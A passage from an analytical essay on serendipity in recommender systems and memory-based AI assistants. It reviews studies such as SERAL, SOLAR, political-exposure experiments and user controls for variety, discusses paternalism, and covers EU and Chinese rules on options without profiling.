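where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before this stage. The fraction measures how much the better suggestion has gained on the worse one. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the target is 1, so two products that started out equally likely should end up with odds of about 2.7 to 1. The penalty grows again beyond that point, which keeps the model from overreacting to a single comparison.

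Xi and colleagues call this preference training critical because, without it, the serendipitous product ranked in the top three in 33.2% of test cases, down from 46.3%. But the version without it also learned from less data. When they replaced preference training with additional ordinary training, the share was 46.4%.

The table shows the live results. The two-week test compared SERAL with a recommender that already promoted serendipity in simpler ways. The four-month comparison was between shoppers who got SerenGPT and related features and a small group who got no serendipity features.

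| Change | Two weeks | Four months |
|---|---|---|
| Serendipitous products, as a share of those shown | +5.70 points | +17.36 points |
| Clicks on them | +29.56% | +819.9% |
| Purchases of them | +27.60% | +969.6% |
| Click rate for all products | −0.01 points | +0.05 points |
| Purchases of all products | −0.71% | +0.98% |
| Users who scrolled past more than 200 products | +0.14% | +3.04% |

In these live figures, a product could count as serendipitous without being clicked, and it could have a new brand or seller instead of a new category. If a new seller alone was enough, an ordinary pasta bowl from an unfamiliar shop would count.

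In the two-week test, the share of serendipitous products rose from 18.33% to 24.03%, an increase of 31%. Clicks on them rose by almost the same proportion. If shoppers saw about as many products in total as before, SERAL showed them more serendipitous ones, and they were about as likely to click on each. That is still an achievement, because a system that searches further for surprises might find less appealing ones.

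Total purchases fell slightly over two weeks and rose slightly over four months. This fits the idea that exploration reduces purchases at first and increases them later, but the two comparisons had different baselines, and Xi and colleagues give no margins of error. They interpret the rise in long scrolling sessions as greater engagement, but a shopper who scrolls past 200 products may also be failing to find the right one.

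### SOLAR: learning from scarce examples

Clicks are a poor substitute for asking people what surprised them, but few datasets contain such answers. *SOLAR* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which also deals with recommenders, presents a way to make more use of the limited data that exists.

In one study, researchers first trained a conventional model on many ordinary choices to predict a user's next item. They then retrained only its last layer on a small set of items that people had labelled serendipitous. Changing so few parameters makes the model less likely to memorise the labels or lose what it had learned about ordinary taste.

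Next, GPT-4 received labelled examples, wrote down what seemed to make an item serendipitous, and reordered the first model's suggestions with a reason for each. This gave Yuan and colleagues a large set of artificial labels. They turned the results into written tasks and trained Llama 3 8B, a much smaller language model, on them. Some of the tasks are reversed, so the model has to infer what a user wanted from what the system recommended.

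In the main test, each model had to pick from a list of 20 items the one a user had actually chosen, so random guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The table compares SOLAR with the best of nine other models on each measure.

| Data | Serendipitous items: SOLAR | Best other model | All chosen items: SOLAR | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 12.8% | 8.9% | 21.6% | 20.6% |
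| Amazon films and TV | 13.1% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| Amazon books | 9.0% | 7.2% | 12.0% | 14.1% |

SOLAR was the best at finding serendipitous items in all three datasets, though it still missed about nine in ten of them. It was the best at finding ordinary items only in MovieLens. Most of the other models did worse than guessing on serendipitous items, which makes sense if they had learned to avoid anything unlike the user's history.

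Yuan and colleagues also asked 53 people to look at a user's history and rate recommendations from 1 to 5. The average ratings support the distinction between serendipity and randomness.

| Recommendations | Relevant | Surprising and delightful |
|---|---|---|
| Random, favouring popular items | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Conventional recommender | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| SOLAR | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Random items scored lowest for pleasant surprise as well as for relevance. But the raters were judging on someone else's behalf, so they could tell that a film was an unusual choice for a person with that history, but not whether it would delight that person. SOLAR has had no live test.

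### Opposing political views

Surprising people with an unfamiliar dish is different from surprising them with an argument against their politics. The results of two well-known field experiments on social media seem to conflict on the effects of showing people opposing political views.

In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, commentators and news organisations on the other political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

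In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less hostile towards the opposing party but did not detectably change their political opinions.

In Bail's experiment, people's opinions on policy hardened, while in Levy's, their feelings about a party softened, so the results conflict less than they seem to. The material also differed, and news articles may provoke people less than a stream of posts by the other side's politicians. Levy's participants could decline the subscription, while Bail's had a financial reason to keep following. Neither experiment shows that exposure to opposing views brings people's opinions closer together.

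A chatbot, unlike a feed, can respond to a person's own reasons for a belief. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people explain why they believed a conspiracy theory to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against their evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But these participants had agreed to discuss the belief, and the theories made factual claims that evidence could count against, whereas disputes about gun control or immigration are partly about values. People might also be more resistant to an unrequested rebuttal from an everyday assistant, since they noticed when Sharma and colleagues' assistant argued against them.

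The political results are therefore a poor guide to recipes or music, because a host who is offered a tagine recipe instead of a lasagne recipe has no position to defend.

### Letting people ask for variety

If unwanted exposure can backfire, one alternative is to let people decide what they see. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a political news recommender. It cites Munson and Resnick (2010), who found that some readers look for a mixture of views while others avoid being challenged. A control that serves both groups could therefore broaden what the first group reads and narrow what the second reads.

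In late 2021, 102 American voters each rated 30 articles in a session of about an hour. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half also saw what the system had inferred about their interests and political leaning on 11 topics, such as taxes and abortion, and could change it with sliders.

The sliders did not make the news more varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of the articles' political leanings fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. On average, readers with sliders moved towards less extreme news, by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.08 for the others. But those who started with the most moderate recommendations moved towards more extreme news. The differences between readers with and without sliders are only suggestive, because they would not pass the researchers' stricter threshold for testing several hypotheses at once.

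The design of the sliders may partly explain this. Each set an average leaning, and none let readers choose a wider range, so a reader who moved from the far left to the centre could get centrist articles instead of a mixture of left and right. The display did make readers more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were.

*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender with a switch that lets viewers ask for a wider range. The system groups films by the meaning of their descriptions and finds the three groups a viewer has watched most in their recent history. When the switch is on, the system takes up to two thirds of the list from other groups, so a list of ten has six films from outside the viewer's top three groups and four from within them.

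For viewers with long histories, this lowered the average similarity between films on the list from 0.34 to 0.26. According to the abstract, 72.7% of long-term users preferred the exploratory list. However, these users were simulated by a language model, and 72.7% was the highest result. The share preferring exploration was as low as 37.7%, depending on the length of the list and the history. Both kinds of list were also poor and near-random, because the system picks films at random within each group. With or without exploration, at most 3% of its lists contained a film the viewer later rated highly, compared with 65% to 80% for a conventional recommender.

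Real people gave more useful answers in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with new features, including settings for how the system uses personal data and two controls for variety. "Adventure" mixes in random videos, and the user sets the proportion with a slider. "Disruption" adds videos that challenge the user's interests or beliefs. These can make up anywhere from one post in fifty to every post, and users can limit them to certain topics.

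Participants were keen on Adventure. Seven of the 19 chose it as the one feature they would keep, and another seven chose saved settings for different moods or tasks. Participants were more hesitant about Disruption, which several thought would suit researchers better than someone relaxing with their phone. Two suggested a gentler name. On a five-point scale, perceived control averaged 2.77 for the apps they already used and 4.51 for the mock-up. But the mock-up's rating covers all the new features, and it had no working recommender, so participants were comparing apps that had frustrated them for years with features they had not seen working.

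Wu and colleagues left feedback buttons off the Adventure and Disruption videos because a system that learns from reactions could gradually steer the surprises back towards familiar tastes. This conflicts with Su and colleagues' account of exploration, in which the purpose is to learn from reactions. A designer has to decide whether an unfamiliar item is there to improve the profile or to give the user a break from it.

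Controls also help only those who use them, and few of Wu and colleagues' participants had explored the settings of their existing apps. Xie and Qi tried to solve this with a system that shows a button once someone has scrolled through about 20 posts. Tapping it brings up a description of the feed, such as 75% food and fashion, and a few options, such as more travel or a complete surprise. The system then replaces 20% to 30% of the posts at each refresh.

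In a lab study, 14 people used this system and 14 others used the same language model in a chat window that responded only when they typed. All began with a feed in which two categories made up about 80% of the posts.

| Result after 15 minutes | System makes suggestions | User has to start |
|---|---|---|
| Categories viewed, out of 14 | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Gain in category entropy | 1.24 bits | 0.43 bits |
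| Self-rated serendipity (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 4.31 |
| Perceived control (1 to 7) | 5.14 | 4.89 |

The difference in perceived control was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that the suggestions felt imposed, although a study this small could miss a moderate effect. Half the people with the waiting chat window hadn't opened it after five minutes, and some later said they didn't know what to write. The experiment can't separate the effect of starting the conversation from the effect of offering options to click. The researchers had also made the feed repetitive on purpose and invited participants to change it.

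This design would be the easiest of these to add to an assistant. After several Italian suggestions, the assistant could point out the pattern and offer another Italian dish, a different cuisine or a surprise. The host would learn that memory had shaped the earlier answers and could choose something different with one click.

### The charge of paternalism

Slokom and Bellogin recommend offering variety as an option. The objection to imposing it is that a company has no business improving people's tastes. If a host asks for an Italian dish, suggesting a tagine is a mistake. If the host asks for any dinner idea and the assistant leaves out a favourite dish for the sake of breadth, the company has put its own view of a good life ahead of the host's.

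Defenders of exposure reply that every setting influences the choice, because some option has to come first. Richard Thaler and Sunstein make this point about defaults in general in *Nudge* (2008), with the example of a cafeteria that has to put some food at eye level. An assistant with memory steers the host towards lasagne, but without memory it would steer everybody towards the few dishes the model suggests most often.

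This reply is right, but it doesn't justify any particular default. A suggestion based on a user's stated taste is at least supported by evidence about that user, while one from outside the profile is a guess. The host's later approval can't fully settle the matter either, because trying tagines may have created the taste for them. But repeated suggestions may also have created a taste for lasagne, if the assistant has suggested it every week for a year.

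Binst and colleagues note that companies may design for serendipity for strategic reasons, such as selling more niche products. Taobao judged SERAL partly by purchases and by how long people scrolled, but shoppers may not benefit from unexpected purchases that benefit the shop.

A more practical test is how much harm a bad suggestion would do. A viewer can skip an unwanted video in two seconds, so a high share of experimental suggestions is tolerable. The host has one chance to feed six guests, so replacing the lasagne with an untested dish would be presumptuous. Adding the tagine below it, with a label that explains why it is there, gives the host only a few more seconds of reading. The label also partly addresses the complaint about paternalism, because people can more easily reject steering that they can see.

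Relying entirely on user choice has a weakness, because many people never open the settings. Five participants in Wu and colleagues' study argued that designers and regulators should take the initiative instead of leaving the burden to users.

### Legal options without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their preferences. The requirement applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

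China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, apply to providers of any size. Providers must let users choose recommendations that do not target their personal characteristics, or switch off algorithmic recommendation. They must also let users select or delete the tags that the system uses to describe them.

Both laws predate ChatGPT, and neither clearly gives users of an assistant the right to an answer without memory. Article 38 can apply to an assistant only if the Commission has designated it, or a part of it such as web search, as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI has reported more than 100 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, which is enough to qualify. Even after designation, lawyers could dispute whether a model that writes one answer is a recommender system, which the Act defines as one that suggests or prioritises information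 for users. The Chinese rules cover assistants more clearly because they define recommendation technology to include algorithms that generate content, but how a provider should apply the option to a chatbot's memory is less obvious.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already let users turn memory off, so a legal right to do so would change little for them. It would also do little to help them discover new things. A feed without profiling may show everyone the same popular videos, and an assistant without memory goes back to recommending obvious choices such as Yo-Yo Ma. The Chinese rules encourage providers to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content, but don't require it.
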